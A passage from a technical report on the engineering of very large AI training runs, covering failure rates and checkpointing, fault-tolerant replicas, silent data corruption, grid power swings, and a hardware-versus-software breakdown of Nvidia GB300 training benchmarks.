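| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | One every 5.0 minutes |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | One every 1.8 minutes |

Lablup's count is too small to give a precise rate, and it includes some machines that had slowed down but not failed. Meta's two figures are harder to reconcile, because the rate per chip is nearly three times as high at 100,000 GPUs as at 32,000.

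Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job. High-bandwidth memory, the scarcest part of the chip package, was the largest single cause, at 23%. Faulty arithmetic units used to be the most common cause but had dropped to 7%, because Meta had learned to remove suspect GPUs quickly. Network switches and cables accounted for 5%.

### Why restarting the whole job stops working

The usual protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. After a failure, the job restarts, loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Suppose that saving a checkpoint pauses training for a time *δ*, that the job saves one every *τ*, and that failures are *M* apart on average. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the share of time lost to saving and repeated work is

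*δ*/*τ* + *τ*/(2*M*).

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

*τ* = √(2 × *δ* × *M*)

and a loss of √(2*δ*/*M*). The table assumes that saving takes 10 seconds and restarting takes 10 minutes, the time Salpekar and colleagues measured on about 100,000 GPUs.

| | Llama 3 cluster | Reference run |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 3.1 hours | 3 minutes |
| Best checkpoint interval | 8 minutes | 1 minute |
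| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 4% | 33% |
| Time lost to restarting | 5% | All of it |

The reference run would make almost no progress, because a restart takes more than three times as long as the average gap between failures. If failures occur at random, only about one restart in 27 would finish before the next failure.

Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster is already close to this point. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that it would train for only 44% of the time because it would spend 10 of every 18 minutes restarting. Their figure doesn't account for the steps it would have to repeat. Finding replacement machines can take up to five minutes, although keeping a few on standby avoids most of that delay. With Meta's own communication software, setting up the network connections takes 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000. Si and colleagues found that this software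 starts as much as 11 times faster than Nvidia's standard library at this scale. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

### Faster checkpoints and spare machines

*FailBench* (2026), a benchmark of fault-tolerance methods, lists several ways to reduce the overhead of checkpoints. The chips can copy their state into the memory of other machines, write it to disk while training continues, or save it just before an expected shutdown. The paper reports finding no earlier study that compared such methods on the same cluster.

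Copying to CPU memory would suit the reference run better than writing to disk. Its master weights and optimizer values take up 240 TB. Writing them to disk in 10 seconds would require 24 TB/s, about 100 times the maximum write speed of the storage behind Lablup's 504 GPUs. If all the chips split the copying, each has only 0.24 GB to save. At the speed Meta measured between GPU and CPU memory (60 milliseconds per gigabyte), copying that much would take about 14 milliseconds, or 1% of a step. The run could save its state at every step and repeat almost no work after a failure. Sending a second copy to another server would protect against the loss of a whole machine.

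Restarting still takes time, but spare machines can shorten it. Google's Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips instead of 8,192 to provide such spares, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Four jobs of 2,048 chips each use 128 of the pod's 144 blocks of 64 chips, which leaves 16 blocks to replace any that fail.

Spare GPUs are more useful in large scale-up domains. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) points out that if tensor parallelism spans a whole rack, one failed GPU disables all 72 and the entire copy of the model they belong to. The paper proposes letting that copy continue on fewer GPUs at a lower speed. In the reference run's layout, each layer uses 64 chips, so a 72-GPU rack could keep eight in reserve, leaving 11% of the accelerators idle.

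### Continuing without the failed part

Meta's newer method divides the cluster into replicas, each with a complete training state, and stops only the one that contains the failed machine:

1. If a GPU does not respond for 60 seconds, the others treat it as failed.
2. Each remaining replica checks whether all its GPUs have received the complete gradients. If so, it updates its weights. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
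3. The remaining replicas continue training while the failed one replaces its broken machine and restarts.
4. To rejoin, the restarted replica copies the latest state from the others while they compute the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step, and the all-reduce gives it the same update as everyone else.

An ordinary all-reduce can't do this, because the communication library fixes the list of participants at the start. In Meta's fault-tolerant version, the CPU selects the participants and the GPU moves the data. This version runs about as fast as the standard all-reduce.

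Salpekar and colleagues tested the method once on 98,000 H100s in 12 replicas. After they disabled one replica, the whole job stopped for about three minutes. Half of that delay came from a bug and from software that prevents sudden changes in power draw. When the replica rejoined, the job lost another 100 seconds.

| Run | Response to a failure | Time spent training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Restart everything | 95–97% | Production run |
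| Gemini 2.5, several pods of 8,960 TPUs | Continue with fewer TPUs | 93.4% | Production run |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | Restart everything | 44% | Calculated |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | Continue with 11 of 12 replicas | 80% | Calculated from one test |

The 80% is somewhat optimistic because it is based on three minutes of standstill per failure, and the two measured delays add up to more than four and a half. At the measured delays, the share would be about 72%. Salpekar and colleagues expect to remove the avoidable half of the first delay but had not yet repeated the test.

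Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) provides better evidence that the approach works, because it describes a complete production run. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each one stopped training for tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and training then continued at about 97% of normal speed during the repair. The chips were computing 93.4% of the time, but 4.5% of the steps were repeats or rollbacks for debugging, so about 89% of the time produced new progress. Jouppi and colleagues report 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run on a measure similar to the 93.4%.

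Losing a replica also temporarily changes the batch size, which could affect the model. Salpekar and colleagues trained sparse models with 3 billion active parameters on 256 GPUs and disabled up to three replicas at a time for as long as 4,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more than the baseline's but ended up no different. *SPARe* (2026) proposes another approach for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, combining redundant computation with checkpoints, but reports only simulated results.

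Meta's method requires extra memory because every replica needs its own full set of optimizer values. The reference run's 1,000 copies of the model share a single set, so losing one copy would destroy part of that set. Sharding a full set across each group of eight copies would solve this problem. Each group would have 8,192 chips, as many as one of Meta's replicas, and memory use would rise from 78 GB to 107 GB per chip. If each repair took ten minutes, fewer than 3% of the chips would be unavailable on average.

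The standstill after each failure is the harder problem. With a failure every three minutes, even a 20-second standstill would take up 11% of the run, and Meta's three-minute standstill would leave no time for training. Learners that do not wait for one another avoid these standstills but may produce a worse model.

### Silent data corruption

A faulty chip can also keep running and return wrong numbers without reporting an error. The all-reduce then spreads those wrong numbers to every copy of the model. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers found the faulty server by working out which machine held those parameters.

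*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expected such corruption to affect training every week or two. During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google repeated 0.25% of steps because their results looked suspicious, and 6% of those repeats confirmed a hardware fault, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall.

The best count comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, the reference run would have an incident every two hours, or about 1,100 in 90 days, from about 800 faulty chips.

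Testing chips before deployment catches only some of these faults. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and report that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Many faults appear only with particular input values, and some only after months of use. Pre-deployment tests found a quarter of the faults, while 40% appeared about a year after deployment.

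Lei and colleagues therefore check calculations during training. If *C* = *A* × *B*, then the row sums of *C* must equal *A* multiplied by the row sums of *B*. For example:

- *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93.
- The row sums of *B* are 11 and 15, and *A* times these also gives 41 and 93.

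If a chip had calculated 23 instead of 22, the sums would differ. The check needs far less arithmetic than the multiplication. Ordinary rounding also causes small differences, so the software takes its sums from the 32-bit results before the chip rounds them to fewer bits. It repeats suspicious calculations while the chip is waiting in the pipeline and compares the results bit by bit.

Recomputing activations provides another check that adds little work, because the chip calculates the same values twice anyway. ByteDance used both checks on jobs of around 10,000 GPUs, where they slowed training by 0.86%. Lei and colleagues detected all eight machines with known faults, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests found two. One fault was a flipped bit in HBM that the memory's own error correction had missed.

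Without such checks, most of the computing lost to a faulty chip goes to finding it. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a fault visibly affects 1% of steps, finding it by repeating steps takes 2.9% of the computing needed for the whole run. For a fault that affects 0.01% of steps, it would take nearly three times as much computing as the run. Their system makes two halves of the cluster process identical data and compares the results at the boundaries between pipeline stages. This narrows the search to one group of machines, and training can resume without them while engineers look for the exact GPU.

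### Slow chips

If one chip takes 10% longer on every step, the other 999,999 may have to wait for it. The reference run could then lose almost as much computing as if 100,000 chips were missing.

Lablup cites two studies of how common this is. In the first, which covered clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, slow machines affected 59% of jobs that used 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by 35% on average. The second found that delays affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. The study attributed most of these delays to software problems, such as uneven pipeline stages and pauses to clean up memory, which replacing hardware would not have fixed.

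Slow machines are hard to find because they often produce no error message. Lablup's operators noticed them only by comparing the speeds of different training sessions. They excluded some machines repeatedly, and 3 of the cluster's 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions.

Meta's monitoring software instead measures how long each GPU spends in collectives. The slow GPU usually has the lowest total because it arrives last, when the others are already waiting. The software collects data every 5 to 20 seconds and analyses it in less than 5 seconds, even for jobs with more than 32,000 GPUs. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate faults that made jobs hang, it identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time.

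### Power swings

An H100's power draw can fall by 80% within milliseconds when it switches from computing to communicating, according to *EasyRider* (2026). In a synchronous job, all the chips do this together. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of 66.7 MW for 100,000 H100s. If the power draw of each of the reference run's million accelerators fell by 80% from 1,400 watts, the site's demand would drop by 1.1 GW, more than half its supply.

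This is close to the worst case. Chips that overlap communication with computation have fewer idle moments, and some chips, like the H100s that Fernandez and colleagues tested, use a lot of power even while they wait.

The frequency of the swings can matter as much as their size. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, found that most of the variation in a large training job's power draw was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Power grids have natural frequencies in the same range. Regions joined by long transmission lines can swing against each other below about 1 cycle per second, and neighbouring generators can do so between 1 and 2.5. The reference run's 1.2-second step corresponds to about 0.8 cycles per second.

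Turbine shafts twist at higher frequencies, starting at about 7 cycles per second, and prolonged resonance can damage them. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that training loads can also fluctuate 5 to 30 times per second during the computing phase.

In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida drove one such oscillation of about 200 MW, which spread and stopped only when operators disconnected the plant. The oscillation caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job could produce a much larger swing.

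Utilities can limit how fast a site's demand changes, how far it may vary over short periods and how much of the variation may fall within critical frequencies. Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to meet such limits:

| Remedy | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Runs extra matrix multiplications when a GPU would otherwise be idle | Wastes energy and slows training by up to 5% |
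| GPU firmware | Sets a minimum power level and limits how fast power can change | Wastes energy and can't meet the strictest limits |
| Energy storage in each rack | Charges while the chips wait and discharges while they compute | Extra hardware, which would have to be very large to cover the start and end of a job |

The firmware in Nvidia's GB200 can keep a GPU's power draw at or above 90% of its rating. In a simulation based on measurements from a real job, this floor increased energy use by 10.5%. Short peaks can still reach 110%, so power can still vary by 20% of the rating. A 100 MW job would therefore need additional smoothing if the utility allowed it to vary by only 10 MW.

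*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software for GB200s that completely removed the power pulses caused by training on a large cluster.

Storage is the only one of the three that does not waste energy by design, and it could also lower a site's peak demand. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining it with GPU controls, which can handle the slower power changes at the start and end of a job. These changes need care because power plants can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to Nvidia. A failure that stops every chip at once leaves the grid with more power than it can use. The GPUs can then keep drawing power and reduce it gradually, but a job that fails every few minutes would waste energy each time.

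## Hardware gains and software gains measured on the same job

By July 2026, Nvidia had trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs in GB300 racks at 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU, which it calls a world record. That is 2.7 times the 606 TFLOP/s in earlier results from GB200 racks. These are the company's own figures. Better software accounts for more of the gain than the newer chip does.

### What the chip can explain

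The two systems have almost the same peak speed at 8 bits. Before the launch, SemiAnalysis estimated that the GPU in a GB200 rack would peak at 2,500 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, which implies about 5,000 at 8 bits. Epoch AI's estimate for the B300 is also about 5,000. The record run used the 8-bit MXFP8 format and reached 33% of that peak.

Nvidia does not state the precision or software version behind the 606. If that run used 16-bit arithmetic, moving to 8 bits doubled the peak but would have raised the actual speed much less. In tests with Nvidia's November 2025 software, the same change made DeepSeek-V3 28% faster on GB200s and 13% faster on GB300s. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* helps explain why. Yan and colleagues found that matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the time in the dense Llama 3 405B but less than half in DeepSeek-V3. Even if 8-bit arithmetic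 halved the multiplication time, DeepSeek-V3 would run less than a third faster.

The B300 has other advantages over the B200, including 50% more memory and twice the speed at the exponentials that attention needs. Measuring their combined effect requires running the same software on both systems. Nvidia's *Performance*, a set of benchmark tables for its training software, includes results for both systems on the June 2026 release. Nvidia's archive covers November and February, and separate tables cover the April and August releases. All results below are for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs in MXFP8.

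| Software release | GB200 (TFLOP/s per GPU) | GB300 (TFLOP/s per GPU) | GB300's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1,003 | 1,088 | 8% |
| February 2026 | 1,028 | 1,199 | 17% |
| April 2026 | 1,090 | 1,290 | 18% |
| June 2026 | 1,292 | 1,648 | 28% |
| August 2026 | 1,276 | 1,635 | 28% |

With the June software, GB200 racks ran the job more than twice as fast as the 606 result. The newer hardware therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.3 in the 2.7-fold gain. Software, and possibly lower precision, accounts for the remaining factor of 2.1.

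The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia chose a different layout for each system, and the November model lacked a small module that predicts an extra token ahead. At least until April, Nvidia also forced the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts. The router in a real run spreads them unevenly, which would probably make training slower.

### Why the shares depend on the order

The GB300 with June software was 64% faster than the GB200 with November software. There are two ways to divide this gain:

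- If a developer replaces the racks first, the hardware adds 8% and the software then adds 51%.
- If it updates the software first, the software adds 29% and the hardware then adds 28%.

Both calculations are correct. They differ because the new software helped the GB300 more than the GB200, and one reason is memory. Nvidia's account of the June 2026 results in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, describes recording a whole training step as a CUDA graph, a sequence of kernels that the GPU can run without waiting for the CPU to launch each one. This was difficult with sparse models because the CPU needed the number of tokens each expert would receive before it could launch the next kernel. Nvidia rewrote the kernels to read these numbers directly from the GPU's memory.

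The graph takes up memory. A GB300 has room for it, while a GPU with less memory may have to recompute activations or divide the model among more chips. In the June tests, the GB300s used two pipeline stages and the GB200s used four.

Nvidia also gives separate gains for most of the changes it made for DeepSeek-V3:

| Change | Gain in overall speed |
|---|---|
| CUDA graph for the whole step, with fused kernels | More than 8% |
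| Better overlap of expert exchanges with computation | 8% |
| Faster routing and sorting of tokens | 5% |
| More even pipeline stages | 4% |

Together these gains compound to 27%, the same as the rise from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s that Nvidia reports over three months on unchanged GB300s. The match is partly luck, since Nvidia also moved attention to 8 bits and gives no figure for that change. The breakdown applies only to this model. On GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller sparse model, the CUDA graph and fused kernels alone made training 93% faster.

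The gains also depend on one another. Earlier in 2026, Nvidia's recommended set-up for GB200 racks did not overlap expert exchanges with computation, because NVLink was fast enough and the overlap gave the CPU more work. Once the CUDA graph removed that work, overlap became worthwhile even inside a rack. Part of the 8% gain from overlap therefore depends on the graph, which needs the memory.

### Methods built for racks

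Nvidia's tables also include the B300 in conventional eight-GPU servers. With the June software, these servers trained DeepSeek-V3 at 920 TFLOP/s per GPU on 256 GPUs, so the GB300 racks were 79% faster with the same type of chip. On two small models that fit on eight GPUs, where both systems use only NVLink, the racks were 7 to 11% faster. Most of the difference on DeepSeek-V3 therefore probably comes from the racks' larger scale-up domain.

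This comparison is closer than the earlier one between Nvidia's racks and the Allen Institute's servers, because the model, software and number of GPUs are the same. But the result still depends on the software as well as the rack. Between February and June, new software raised the racks' speed by 37% and the servers' by 19%. Engineers had optimised it for a system in which 32 or 64 GPUs can exchange tokens over NVLink. The popularity of sparse models also influences the hardware, because Nvidia designs its racks to keep expert exchanges on NVLink.

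### How long software gains can continue

Nvidia says that software alone made GB300 racks 1.5 times as fast in six months, which fits the 51% gain between November and June. That pace is unlikely to last. On the dense Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit training became only 4 to 5% faster over the same period on either system. DeepSeek-V3 started at a lower utilization and was still at 33% of the 8-bit peak in June, while Llama reached 53% on the GB300. At Llama's utilization, DeepSeek-V3 would train 1.6 times as fast as it did in June. The August release brought no further gain.

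Training on older chips improved similarly. On unchanged H100s, utilization for GPT-3 in 16-bit arithmetic rose from 34% to 54% during 2024, according to a summary of SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025).

Very large software gains usually mean that the starting point was poor. PyTorch's training package TorchTitan sped up sixfold on GB300s, from 199 to 1,197 TFLOP/s, but Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* describes the starting point as an unoptimised baseline. Google's JAX improved almost tenfold, to 1,025 TFLOP/s, and both remained well behind Nvidia's own software.

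### Time to reach a target

MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* benchmarks measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality, whereas TFLOP/s measure only how fast the system calculates. Companies submit results in successive rounds, so readers can compare newer and older software on the same type of chip.

In the November 2025 round, 2,560 Blackwell GPUs trained Llama 3.1 405B to the target in 18.79 minutes. Nvidia calculates that performance per GPU was 42% higher than in the previous round, when the largest entry used 2,496 GPUs. It attributes the gain to 4-bit training and general software improvements but does not separate their effects. The lower precision could explain most of the gain, because in the June 2026 tables GB200s train this model 38 to 49% faster in 4 bits than in 8, depending on the 8-bit format.

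A sparse model may gain much less. Nemotron 3 Super ran only 2 to 4% faster in 4 bits than in 8 with Nvidia's August software, and it is closer than Llama to the sparse model assumed in the reference run.

The same Llama result was three times as fast as Nvidia's earlier one on the same number of Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. Most of this gain came from the hardware. With the same June 2026 software and 8-bit arithmetic, a GB200 does 2.6 times as much work per second as an H100, close to the 2.5-fold difference in peak speed. A new generation of chips can therefore speed up dense-model training by about as much as it raises peak speed.

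A higher peak does not always help. The B300's 4-bit peak is 50% above the B200's, but on Llama 3.1 405B the GB300 leads the GB200 by 21% in 4 bits, slightly less than the 22 to 24% in 8 bits. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the 4-bit lead was 51% with the April software, but the GB200s also had to split each matrix between two GPUs.

For the June 2026 round, Nvidia claims that GB300s were up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200s at the same scale. The claim appears in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of comments by the participating companies. But Nvidia's chart comparing the two systems includes results from both the November and June rounds, so newer software may have contributed to the speedup.

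### Speed and power

Nvidia attributes part of the GB300's advantage to a larger power budget. Going by the chips' ratings of 1,400 and 1,200 watts, the GB300 is 28% faster on DeepSeek-V3 but uses 17% more power, so the gain per watt is about 9%. For a site with a fixed supply of 2 GW, the gain per watt matters more than speed per chip. Faster software could raise the site's output without a larger supply, although busier chips may draw somewhat more power.

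KRAI, a British benchmarking firm, compares two Hopper-generation systems in the same MLPerf collection. It reports that the GH200 drew about 510 watts per chip and took 30 to 35% longer to finish a fine-tuning job than the H200, which drew about 700 watts. KRAI concludes that power largely explains the difference in speed.

### Learning per FLOP

A change in training settings can shorten a benchmark run without making the chips faster. Hewlett Packard Enterprise trained Llama 3.1 405B on one GB300 rack, in the part of MLPerf that allows such changes. The first run took 475 minutes. Using fewer warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises gradually, cut the time to 158 minutes, and also using a smaller batch cut it to 50 minutes.

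The rack therefore reached the target almost ten times as fast because it needed less computation, not because it did more per second. A long pre-training run could not save nearly as much computation, because warm-up is only a small part of it and a million chips need large batches to have enough work to divide among them. The critical batch size is also small early in training, so a benchmark that ends after a short run favours smaller batches than a frontier model would use.

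Lower precision has the opposite effect. A GB300 trains Llama 3.1 405B 49% faster in NVFP4 than in MXFP8. If the model then needed 14% more tokens to reach the same loss, the rough estimate used above for a 0.4% gap, the net speedup would be 31%. MLPerf training times include this slowdown, at least up to the target quality, because a model that learns more slowly takes longer to reach it. Nvidia switched the last few training steps to 8 bits to recover accuracy.

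Sparse models and better optimizers can also increase learning per FLOP without raising TFLOP/s, and sparse models often lower TFLOP/s. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion parameters per token, so a GPU training it processes about six times as many tokens per second as one training Llama 3.1 405B, despite performing fewer operations per second.

### From thousands of chips to a million

When Nvidia increased the DeepSeek-V3 test from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, each GPU kept 98.5% of its speed. TorchTitan and JAX kept 97%. MLPerf results from CoreWeave, a cloud company, extend to 8,192 GB300s and show larger losses:

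| GPUs | Time to target | Speedup from doubling the GPUs | Total GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 minutes | – | 11,300 GPU-minutes |
| 4,096 | 3.09 minutes | 1.79 times | 12,700 GPU-minutes |
| 8,192 | 2.02 minutes | 1.53 times | 16,500 GPU-minutes |

With four times as many GPUs, CoreWeave trained the model only 2.7 times as fast, though it calls this "near-linear scaling". The training times alone do not show how much of the shortfall came from communication. If CoreWeave used larger batches on the larger clusters, the model may also have needed more tokens to reach the target.

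Llama 3.1 405B scales better, probably because it needs much more arithmetic per token. In November 2025, its training performance per GPU on 5,120 GPUs was 85% of that on 512.

None of these tests is close to the conditions of the reference run. In Nvidia's 256-GPU test, each GPU processed about 65,000 tokens per step, and a step took about 10 seconds. In the reference run, each chip processes 100 tokens per step. The model needs far more arithmetic for each token, but each chip still does only about a fourteenth as much arithmetic per step, which leaves much less computation to overlap with the gradient exchange. A two-minute benchmark is also too short to show the effect of failures, because at the Llama 3 failure rate a cluster of 8,192 GPUs would have one only about every six hours.
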